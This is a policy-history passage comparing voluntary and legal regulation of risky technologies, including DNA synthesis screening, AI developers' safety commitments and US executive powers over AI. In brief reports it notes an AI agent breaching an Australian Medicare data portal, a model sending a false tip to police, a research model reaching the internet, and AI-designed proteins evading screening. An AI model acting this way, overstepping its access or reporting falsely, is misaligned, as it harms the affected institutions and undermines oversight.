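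The US Federal Trade Commission changed its mind after a second survey. In February 2000 its staff examined a random sample of 335 busy commercial sites and 91 of the 100 most popular. They checked whether each site told people what data it collected, gave them a choice about how the data was used, let them see it and kept it secure. In the random sample, 88% of sites now posted some statement about privacy, but only 20% did all four things even in part, compared with 42% of the most popular sites. Only 8% of the random sample displayed the seal of an industry privacy programme. The 1998 and 2000 samples were not identical, but companies had clearly improved what an inspector could see most easily far more than what they did with the data.

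In May 2000, after a survey found weak privacy protections on commercial websites, the Federal Trade Commission voted 3 to 2 to ask Congress for a law setting basic online privacy standards, with an agency to write the details. In October 2001 a new chairman, Timothy Muris, withdrew the request and promised more enforcement of existing law. A Senate committee approved a privacy bill in 2002, but the full Senate never voted on it. California passed its own privacy law in 2018. In 2022 another broad federal bill passed a House committee by 53 to 2, but it also stalled.

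### DNA synthesis screening, 2002 to 2026

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus. To guard against this, they can screen orders by checking each sequence against known hazards and checking who the customer is. Concern grew in 2002, when scientists in New York made infectious poliovirus from its published genetic sequence and mail-order DNA. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) is the source for much of the history since then.

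Congress acted early but only against smallpox, making unauthorised synthesis of the virus a crime in 2004, punishable by 25 years to life in prison. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably covered the one used in the smallpox vaccine, and two years later the government's biosecurity advisers recommended repeal. The advisers also wanted mandatory common standards for screening, and federal funding only for researchers who bought from compliant suppliers. Officials preferred voluntary guidance because they could update it more easily than a law and would not need a new regulator.

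Meanwhile, the industry was writing its own rules. In 2009 two of the largest suppliers proposed a cheaper, fully automatic check with no human review. Critics said it was weaker than many firms' existing checks, and the two companies withdrew it within months. That November they joined three others in a consortium whose protocol required expert review of suspicious orders and eight years of record-keeping. The health department issued its voluntary guidance in October 2010.

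Compliance was widespread, but outsiders seldom tested it. In 2024 researchers reported ordering disguised DNA fragments from which a skilled person could have reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus. Of the 38 companies they approached, 36 were willing to supply the fragments, including 12 consortium members. The consortium replied that the sellers had known the orders came from prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. That objection is fair for customer checks, but it doesn't explain why the sequences raised so little concern.

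Binding rules then arrived through presidential orders. President Biden's AI order of October 2023 called for a screening framework, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy released its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) the following April. From 26 April 2025, federally funded researchers were to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed it. Nine days later, President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they took 18 months. Epstein and colleagues describe researchers who did not know which rules applied to them during that time.

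The replacement policy came on 5 November 2026. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how it will work when it takes full effect in October 2027. Suppliers must run every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA, through software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years, as the 2009 protocol also required. NIST will test suppliers instead of relying on their own claims. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy covers only people and institutions that take federal research money. NIST's work also depends on funding that Congress may not provide, and a later president can change the policy.

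Two bipartisan bills in Congress would cover the whole DNA synthesis market. Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Senate bill in January 2026, and the House bill went to committee on 31 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). In June, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined leaders of DNA companies in asking for such a law, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The DNA companies' signatures are more persuasive because those companies would pay for the screening, although a law would also stop rivals from undercutting them by skipping checks. The European Union is considering its own mandate, with fines of up to 5% of global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, expect the EU to adopt it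 in 2027.

### The five cases compared

| Case | First route | What prompted the push for law | Who took part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US medicines | Legislation, 1906 | Press exposés; then poisonings in 1937 and birth defects in 1961–62 | Federal officials, journalists, senators, manufacturers | Stronger laws in 1938 and 1962 |
| Recombinant DNA | Self-regulation, 1974 | Public alarm after Asilomar; Harvard's laboratory | Scientists, NIH, Cambridge residents, Congress | City law in 1977; federal guidelines but no federal law |
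| British embryo research | Self-regulation, 1985, after an official inquiry | The inquiry's report and the threat of a ban | Expert committee, medical bodies, MPs | National licensing law in 1990 |
| US online privacy | Self-regulation, 1990s | Surveys of websites | FTC, companies, Congress | Law for children in 1998; no general law from the 2000 request |
| DNA synthesis screening | Self-regulation, early 2000s | Laboratory demonstrations, weak tests, worries about AI | Suppliers, scientists, agencies, two presidents | Funding condition in 2026; bills in committee |

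### Does a law need a disaster?

Legislators can act on a risk before it causes a disaster. Cambridge, Massachusetts, regulated genetic engineering and Britain regulated embryo research, though neither had harmed anyone, and Congress protected children's data without a catastrophe to prompt it. They acted most easily where the people being regulated were few, local or willing. British doctors and scientists had a particular reason to want a licensing law, because the likely alternative was a criminal ban.

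A disaster made more difference when Congress faced a large industry that opposed the bill. The 1933 drug bill stalled for over four years, then passed about eight months after the poisonings. Congress restored the strength of Kefauver's weakened bill in under three months. In each case, supporters had already spent years drafting and arguing for a text, and the deaths led Congress to pass it. They would have had much less to pass if they had started writing after the disaster. Industry consent does not guarantee a law, as the pending DNA bills show.

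A disaster does not always lead to a new law. In 1955 Cutter Laboratories released polio vaccine containing live virus, which paralysed about 200 people and killed ten. Officials used their existing powers to tighten testing rules, and Congress passed no reform like that of 1938. Histories of drug regulation focus on the disasters that led to new laws, which makes the link between disaster and law look stronger than it was.

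Waiting for a disaster also assumes that society can survive it and then fix the rules. That was true of Elixir Sulfanilamide, because inspectors recovered about 234 of the 240 gallons made and Congress could prevent similar poisonings by requiring safety tests. An engineered pandemic might kill millions before anyone traced its cause. People who hope that a smaller accident will come first and force a law are relying on luck, both for the size of the accident and for the lesson politicians draw from it.

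### Did voluntary rules lead to law or replace it?

In Britain, voluntary licensing led to a law. An inquiry had already recommended a statutory authority when the voluntary authority began work, so everyone could treat it as a stopgap. Parliament then inherited a licensing system that had been running for several years. If ministers had let the voluntary system continue indefinitely, researchers who disliked a decision could have ignored it.

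For recombinant DNA, the guidelines largely took the place of a federal law. Once most companies were complying without a statute, passing one would have added less safety. Scientists also lowered their estimate of the risk at about the same time, which further weakened the case for a law, and it is hard to say which change mattered more. Self-regulation worked less well for online privacy. It gave the FTC a reason to advise Congress to wait in 1999, and soon after the agency had evidence that self-regulation was failing, a change of leadership ended the chance of a law.

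Rules for DNA screening have developed more slowly. The industry's protocol shaped government guidance, which shaped the funding rules, and the bills in Congress now draw on all of them. But the advisers proposed a funding condition in 2006, and a version with independent testing came only 20 years later. Epstein and colleagues mention one expert whose position changed along with the field's. In 2010 Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University praised the voluntary guidance and argued against stricter oversight. In 2021 she testified for a Maryland bill that would have fined uncertified suppliers up to $1,000 a day. The state's technology council opposed it, arguing partly that regulation should be federal, and the sponsor withdrew the bill.

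Like Hemphill and Longstreet, the legal scholar Tracy Pearl prefers voluntary rules. She argues that they have worked in other fast-moving fields and suit AI better than American legislation, which she expects to be slow, poorly informed and prone to deadlock. The DNA guidance had the flexibility she values, but officials left it unchanged from 2010 to 2023, although the technology moved on and a review began in 2018. Voluntary rules still need someone with the time and motive to update them. The City of Cambridge built updates into its *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), under which amendments to the federal definitions it relies on count as approved unless the city's health commissioner acts on them within 60 days.

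### How far can five cases support a lesson?

These five cases are well known partly because somebody demanded a law. They leave out technologies that companies quietly made safe, and those that hurt people without anyone organising a campaign. Four of the cases are American, and the British one might have gone differently elsewhere. Several American commissions studied reproductive medicine and embryo research over the following decades, but none produced a regulator like Britain's, so the British case doesn't show how a technology naturally comes to be regulated. Five cases are also too few to calculate a meaningful rate at which voluntary rules turn into laws.

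Hindsight especially distorts judgments of how recombinant DNA was governed. People cite Asilomar as a success because the feared epidemics never came, but that may owe as much to the technology being benign as to scientists being careful. In 1976, the members of the Cambridge board had to decide without knowing whether epidemics would come. If the same guidelines had failed to stop an outbreak in 1980, historians would now blame Congress for dropping the bills of 1978. The quality of a rule depends on what people could reasonably have known when they made it.

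### What is different about AI?

The NIH could enforce its guidelines because it paid for the research. The 2026 DNA policy also relies on federal funding, and it reaches most of the market because federally funded entities make up roughly three quarters of American customers for synthetic DNA, according to estimates in *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids*. Frontier AI developers, however, get most of their money from investors and private customers. The government can refuse to buy from a developer that ignores its rules, but the developer can usually afford to lose that business. Attaching rules to federal money, which worked for genetic engineering without a new federal statute, is therefore much weaker for AI.

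AI also changes faster than any of the five technologies did. Britain took eight years from appointing a committee to passing a law, and the American drug reform of 1938 took five years from first bill to law. Developers now replace their leading models several times a year, so a legislature that began an inquiry today and moved at the British pace would be regulating systems very different from those the inquiry had examined. The Cambridge board took four months, which would be fast enough, but it was deciding on one kind of experiment in one city, and national guidelines already existed.

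All of these technologies except perhaps the website are dual-use to some degree, meaning the same ability can heal or harm. One AI system can do both for millions of users at once. An inspector could visit a Harvard laboratory in 1977 or a British clinic in 1991, but a frontier model runs in many places, and if its developer publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and nobody can recover the copies. An AI law that came into force only after a dangerous release could not get those copies back the way the FDA's inspectors recovered the elixir.

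AI is also weakening DNA screening, one of the older safeguards. In 2025 researchers showed that AI-designed proteins could get past some screening tools, though a software patch caught all but 3% of the malicious orders in a second test. Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, who work on DNA screening at the non-profit Sentinel Bio, welcomed the November policy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (2026) but warned that AI agents may defeat many current screening methods unless suppliers update them. They have campaigned for screening for years but accept that they may one day have to give it a lower priority.

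## Have AI developers kept their voluntary promises?

Researchers tested DNA suppliers by sending them disguised orders, but there is no equally simple way to check an AI developer's security or pre-release testing. Most of the evidence on AI promises therefore comes from what companies publish about themselves and from incidents that become public later.

### The 2023 commitments to the White House

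Fifteen companies signed the White House commitments in 2023, and Apple joined them in July 2024. All 16 made essentially the same eight promises. They would have staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, and would share what they learned about risks with governments and one another. They would also guard unreleased model weights and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The other four promises covered labelling AI-made audio and images, public reports on each model, research on social harms, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

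*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how well companies kept their promises. It splits the eight promises into 30 indicators, based on their wording, and scores each company 1 or 0 on each indicator. For example, the promise on model weights became three indicators: keeping the weights in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it.

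A company earned a point only if material it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it did what the indicator described. Leaks, press reports and outside analysis did not count. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from vague wording, such as "protect children".

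Wang and colleagues report an average score of 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of the 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, averaged 74%, and the other ten companies about 40%. The Forum's technical guidance may have helped its members, but companies that already took safety seriously may also have been keener to join. Researchers faced the same selection problem with Responsible Care, except that the worse performers joined that programme.

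Companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each met two of the three indicators, Amazon and Google each met one, and the other eleven companies met none. This is among the most important of the eight promises for catastrophic risk, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

The overall average is somewhat inflated. Four of the 30 indicators concern labelling audio and images, and companies that make no audio or image models received all four points, which added 13 percentage points to their scores. On the other hand, some of the eleven companies that scored zero on weight security hardly develop models of their own, so they had less to protect.

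### What scoring by disclosure can miss

A company may keep a promise without publishing any evidence. The commitments required companies to publish only the promised public reports, and a detailed account of how a company protects its model weights could help someone steal them. The 17% score for security therefore reflects only what companies have documented, and their actual security may be better. Secrecy is a weaker excuse for the low average score of 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, because a company that runs a reward scheme needs outsiders to know about it.

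Scoring by disclosure can also give too much credit. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed, gives other examples. Google, Microsoft and Meta ran reward schemes that technically met the commitment but left out jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards. OpenAI reportedly rushed its internal tests of GPT-4o in a week, and a whistleblower told the *Washington Post* that staff had planned the launch party before knowing whether the model was safe. A company can earn the point for internal red-teaming whether its tests last one week or three months.

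Even a perfect score would not show that the promises had changed what companies did. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but a company selling a model would do that anyway. To estimate the effect of the commitments, researchers would need to know what each company did before signing, or to compare it with similar companies that never signed. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after making a promise, companies publish a report on what they have changed. The White House set up no way to monitor the 2023 commitments, so nobody collected that information at the time.

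The July 2023 version also left a large gap because it applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market. A developer slightly behind the leaders could release a new model without the commitments applying to it. The September version covered any model more powerful than the company's previous best.

### The Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks

The Seoul commitments of May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, and the number later rose to 20. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models, decide in advance which risks it would consider "intolerable", and publish a safety framework. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below the intolerable level.

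The 20 companies had agreed to publish their frameworks by the next AI summit, held in Paris in February 2025. By that November, twelve had done so and eight had not, including all three Chinese signatories, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.ai. The deadline seems to have helped. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all released their frameworks around the time of the summit, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) notes that companies announced over half of the existing frameworks that year.

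It is much harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve documents on 65 criteria, drawing on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, though the researchers accept that this may be natural in such a young field. More seriously, the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to predict what a company would do, or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

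Some companies have acted on their test results. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report that several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Frameworks are meant to produce roughly this kind of response. In these cases, though, the companies could still sell the models, so adding safeguards cost them far less than cancelling a release would have.

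Companies have also rewritten their frameworks, tightening some commitments and loosening others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023 committed it to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. In May 2025, shortly before first applying its stricter security standard to a model, Anthropic narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against some sophisticated insiders. The third version of the policy, in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if rivals did not. Anthropic instead promised to publish safety goals and report regularly on risk. It argued that if only careful developers paused, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

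OpenAI made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised *Preparedness Framework* allows it to relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must publicly disclose that it is relaxing them and judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk. The revision also removed persuasion from the dangerous abilities the framework tracks. OpenAI later added stricter steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes written safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough, and a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release. Google extended its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation and some large-scale internal uses of models.

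The two biggest retreats both concern what a company will do when its rivals do not hold back, as one would expect from the safety game. Anthropic and OpenAI each announced a new promise, so neither broke its old one in the ordinary sense. But no one could have relied on the 2023 policy to stop a dangerous training run in 2026, because that promise no longer existed.

### The accord of September 2026

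The accord that six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, is narrower than the 2023 list. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four commitments:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and the company should ensure that its models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
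2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from those teams and the auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Companies already use internal audit, external audit and board committees to oversee their finances. Applied to AI, these could stop a manager who wants to launch on time from holding back bad news. But the internal team and the external auditor report to the board, not to the public. And in finance, the law punishes companies that publish false accounts.

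Semafor and Politico reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, one of the signatories, conceived the accord, wrote the first draft and circulated it before the White House lunch, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped win support (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Companies that write their own promises have little reason to include one they expect to break. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed. Both companies had scored above average on the 2023 commitments, so signing the accord is a poor guide to which companies are careful.

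The accord set no dates or penalties. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) quotes the accord's suggestion that "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law over time. On the same day, a Republican senator blocked a bill to impose binding safety duties. When reporters asked Trump why the public should trust technology leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people." In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of Americans that month, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

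The accord has supporters outside the industry and the administration. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it in many ways a positive step towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but cautions that it leaves other questions about governing the technology unanswered. He writes for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that generally prefers private rules to new regulation, so its qualified support is unsurprising. His central point is still reasonable, because before September these six companies had no common promise to have both outside auditors and board committees check their safety controls, and later rules can build on a shared structure.

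The companies added deadlines on 3 December, after meeting the administration's AI task force. By 31 December, each is to hire an auditor, form its internal team and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies will only "aim" to hold the board committee's first compliance review by that date.

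These deadlines make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments were. From 1 January, a journalist can ask each company for the name of its auditor. The quality of the audits will be harder to judge, because each company writes its own minimum standards and has to hire its auditor a month before those standards are due. The accord also does not establish who sets standards for the auditors.

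Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's business and open to public checking. The accord's December dates make it more precise than its predecessor. It is no better suited to different businesses, since Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, made the same promises as OpenAI. Public checking is still its weakest point, because a company could hire an auditor on time, receive a damning report and keep it private without breaking any of the four commitments.

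Governments and charities also continue to collect pledges that are more general. In December, companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, which the Ditchley Foundation drafted after a meeting that King Charles III hosted in Scotland. LaCasse describes them in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* as promoting a "human-centred approach" to AI. A researcher would have the same trouble scoring companies on that phrase as on "protect children".

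### Pauses and late reports in 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each paused or delayed training, though no law or regulator required it. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its training. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. It then cut frontier training off from the live internet. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

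These decisions suggest that developers will sometimes give up time for safety. Six weeks is a real sacrifice for a company competing with several others for the same customers. OpenAI's September pause is weaker evidence of restraint than Anthropic's delay, since OpenAI was responding to a failure that had already happened, but many companies would have fixed the fault without stopping work.

The pauses were short, however. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's smaller-scale research also continued. Because the company had dropped its promise to stop unilaterally nine months earlier, the delay was a voluntary decision by its leaders in November, and they may decide differently next time.

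The companies have a worse record of disclosing incidents. In June an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), in Information Age, reports that the Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". In July Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked it as spam, so it probably did little harm, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

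Part of such a delay may come from a company noticing an incident late, rather than staying silent about it. Slow detection is also worrying, because the internal controls in the September accord work only if somebody notices when a model gets into the wrong system. If an agent had stolen dangerous data or damaged a hospital's records, a delay of two or three months for either reason would have been far too long.

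The 2023 commitments included a promise to "work toward" sharing information about risks with governments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for this promise, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Yet news of incidents involving these two companies reached Canberra and Philadelphia months late. The agreements with one American agency did not require either company to notify a foreign government or a city police force, and a high score for information sharing was a poor guide to how bad news would be handled. State disclosure laws now require reports of some serious incidents, but none of the voluntary promises set a deadline for telling victims.

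The public knows about these cases partly because the companies published them. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents in 2026, and OpenAI had described 19 by mid-October. A developer that reports few incidents may have safer models, or it may be searching less carefully and disclosing less. Ranking companies by how many incidents they admit would discourage them from looking for them.

Journalists have also uncovered problems that the companies did not volunteer. Duball cites a *New York Times* report, based on company emails, that OpenAI did not heed staff warnings about the security of its models in the months before the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Executives had pressed for faster testing, and the tests went ahead without adequate security checks. There had been a similar complaint about GPT-4o two years earlier, that its launch date left too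 little time for safety work.

### Which promises do companies keep?

The individual indicators give the clearest answer for the 2023 commitments. They vary much more than the company averages do.

| What the companies promised | Companies with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum on safety standards | 16 |
| Report what people should not use the model for | 15 |
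| Share risk information with other companies | 9 |
| Report safety evaluations | 5 |
| Red-team all the listed areas of risk | 2 |
| Share non-public risk information with government | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies usually kept promises that required little of them and that customers or officials could see being kept. Every company described its model's abilities, but fewer than a third reported their safety evaluations, which could have gone in the same document. Every company also earned the point for joining a forum by joining a government consortium, which committed it to very little. A deadline helped with the Seoul frameworks, and the December dates may also help with hiring auditors.

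Companies were much less reliable when a promise was expensive to keep, hard for outsiders to observe or likely to produce embarrassing news, as with promises about security, thorough testing and prompt incident reports. Some of the low scores reflect secrecy more than neglect, and companies may have improved since the scores end in late 2024. But the late reports in 2026 involved two of the three highest scorers, so the pattern is harder to blame on a few careless firms.

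The most important promise in a catastrophe would be the Seoul commitment not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company cannot control. The closest test so far is Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos, but the company could still supply that model to selected users. No developer has yet had to choose publicly between exceeding its own risk threshold and abandoning a leading model altogether, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have given themselves more room to proceed if their rivals do.

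## How far can executive action go without a new law?

In June 2026, the US government used a letter to make a frontier developer withdraw two leading models. No frontier developer has voluntarily abandoned a leading model because of its risks. The letter came ten days after President Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing, and it took effect immediately. It relied on a disputed reading of a 2018 law, and the government lifted the restriction before any court ruled on it.

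### Where the power comes from

An executive order can only use existing powers, and a president has the most freedom when directing the government's own work. The Federal Register text of Order 14409 gives the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on defending civilian government networks. It also requires the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse, which AI companies may join, to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. These measures could make an attack that uses a powerful model less likely to succeed, but they don't restrict what developers build.

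The government is also a large customer and can set conditions on what it buys. Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI* describes a July 2025 order under which agencies may buy only language models that meet certain principles, including "truth-seeking". A similar order could require safety tests. But a developer can avoid such conditions by giving up the sale, and courts have limited how presidents can use this power. In 2022 a federal appeals court largely sided with states that objected when President Biden used it to make federal contractors vaccinate their staff.

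The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets a president collect information about the industries that national defence relies on and make companies put defence orders first. President Biden applied the information-gathering power to AI.

Export controls are the most forceful of these tools. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad, or shares technology with a foreign national inside the United States. It can impose this requirement on a single company by sending it an unpublished "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that the department has fairly regularly used these letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Broader public rules often follow the letters.

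Congress did not write any of these statutes for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough to release. If officials use them for that purpose and someone sues, they have to persuade a court that the wording allows it.

### What the courts allow

The leading case on presidential power is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills so that a strike would not interrupt weapons production. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled against him, 6 to 3. Justice Robert Jackson wrote an opinion that later courts have used as their main guide, in which he ranked a president's power by what Congress had done. It is strongest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes.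 Truman was in the weakest position because in 1947 Congress had considered giving presidents a power to seize plants and decided against it.

Most disputes over executive action on AI would be about whether Congress had authorised it, and the Supreme Court has recently made that harder to show. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide a matter of vast economic and political significance, a rule known as the major questions doctrine. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it ended judges' 40-year-old practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, although Congress can still expressly leave a matter to an agency's discretion.

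Emergency powers have met similar scepticism. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president "regulate" imports after declaring an emergency, and President Trump used it to put tariffs on goods from most countries. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3, in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Three justices in the majority relied partly on the major questions doctrine, while the other three thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough. The Act still lets presidents block many foreign transactions, so it could support some controls on AI. But after this ruling, officials take a large risk if they base a major new power on one general word.

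A court would probably strike down a presidential order requiring every developer to get a federal licence before releasing a frontier model. No statute mentions such a licence, the order would control a major industry, and Congress has debated frontier AI bills without passing one. An order requiring developers to hand over information, or to get a licence before sending a dangerous model to a particular foreign buyer, would be more likely to survive because it is closer to the text of existing statutes.

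Courts are a weaker check on export controls than on most federal rules. The Administrative Procedure Act usually requires agencies to take public comments, and it lets people challenge arbitrary decisions in court. Congress exempted export controls under the 2018 law from most of that act. A company can still argue that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution, but it would have a much harder time winning on the grounds that a decision was unreasonable. Judges also tend to defer to the government on national security.

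### Order 14110 and how long orders last

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act to have the Commerce Department require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. That is ten times the EU's main threshold. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model weights and what their red-team tests had found. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report those too. These rules required only reporting, so a company could still release a model after finding a dangerous ability in it.

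Agencies carried out much of the order. In January 2024 the White House announced that the Commerce Department had begun to compel reports, and by that October the White House counted more than 100 completed actions across the government. The new US AI Safety Institute at NIST made testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to make the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when the administration changed. Critics doubted that a power meant for assessing defence industries could support a continuing duty to report safety tests, and no court settled the question.

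President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, along with 77 other Biden-era orders and memoranda. Linklaters describes this as a signal that he wanted lighter regulation. Three days later he signed Order 14179, which required officials to review all agency actions taken under the revoked order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. The reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. A developer that disliked it in 2023 could have started planning a large model, waited for the election and released the model after the duty ended.

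How long an executive order lasts depends on politics. *To Revoke or Not Revoke?* (Thrower, 2017) studied orders issued between 1937 and 2013 and found that an order is more likely to be revoked when the sitting president is ideologically far from the one who signed it. Executive orders are therefore poorly suited to setting rules on frontier AI if the parties disagree about those rules, because a developer needs to know what it must do over several years and several models.

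The institute continued after the order that had given it much of its work ended. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and its researchers were still testing frontier models in 2026. Its staff and its relationships with developers were useful to a government with very different views on regulation. The new administration saw no such value in the reporting duty, which no statute protected.

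### The December 2025 order against state laws

A president can also use existing powers to resist regulation. In 2025, Republican legislators twice tried to stop states from regulating AI by attaching a moratorium to bills that Congress had to pass. The Senate removed the first moratorium by 99 votes to 1. On 11 December, after both attempts had failed, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It directed agencies including the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and the federal communications and trade commissions to act against state AI laws (Klapper, Unikowsky and colleagues, *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, 2025).

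The order could not preempt those laws by itself, because preemption requires a statute or a valid agency rule made under one. Instead, it created a task force to sue states, had the Commerce Department list state laws it considered burdensome, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. It also directed advisers to draft a federal statute that would preempt state laws, except those on certain subjects, including child safety and the states' own purchases of AI. Baker Botts lists both subjects as exempt from preemption too.

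New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later the same month, and Illinois passed its law in July 2026. The order may still have discouraged other states or led some to weaken their bills, but those effects are harder to observe. The administration could not remove the existing state laws on frontier models without Congress, or a court willing to strike them down one by one. Ropes & Gray report that the White House sent Congress its recommendations for a single national standard in March 2026.

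| Order | What it meant for developers | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 14110, October 2023 | Reports on very large training runs and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
| 14179, January 2025 | An end to measures that conflicted with the new policy | A federal AI Action Plan in July 2025 |
| The December 2025 order | Federal opposition to state laws they would otherwise have to obey | New York and Illinois passed laws anyway |
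| 14409, June 2026 | An optional government review before release | A completed but unpublished framework |

### Eighteen days in June 2026

The White House planned to sign an earlier version of Order 14409 in late May and had invited AI executives to the Oval Office. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House cancelled the event after an overnight campaign by prominent technology figures, including Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks, the administration's former AI adviser. The May draft would have let the government examine a model for up to 90 days. The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced the limit to 30 days. Both versions described the review as voluntary.

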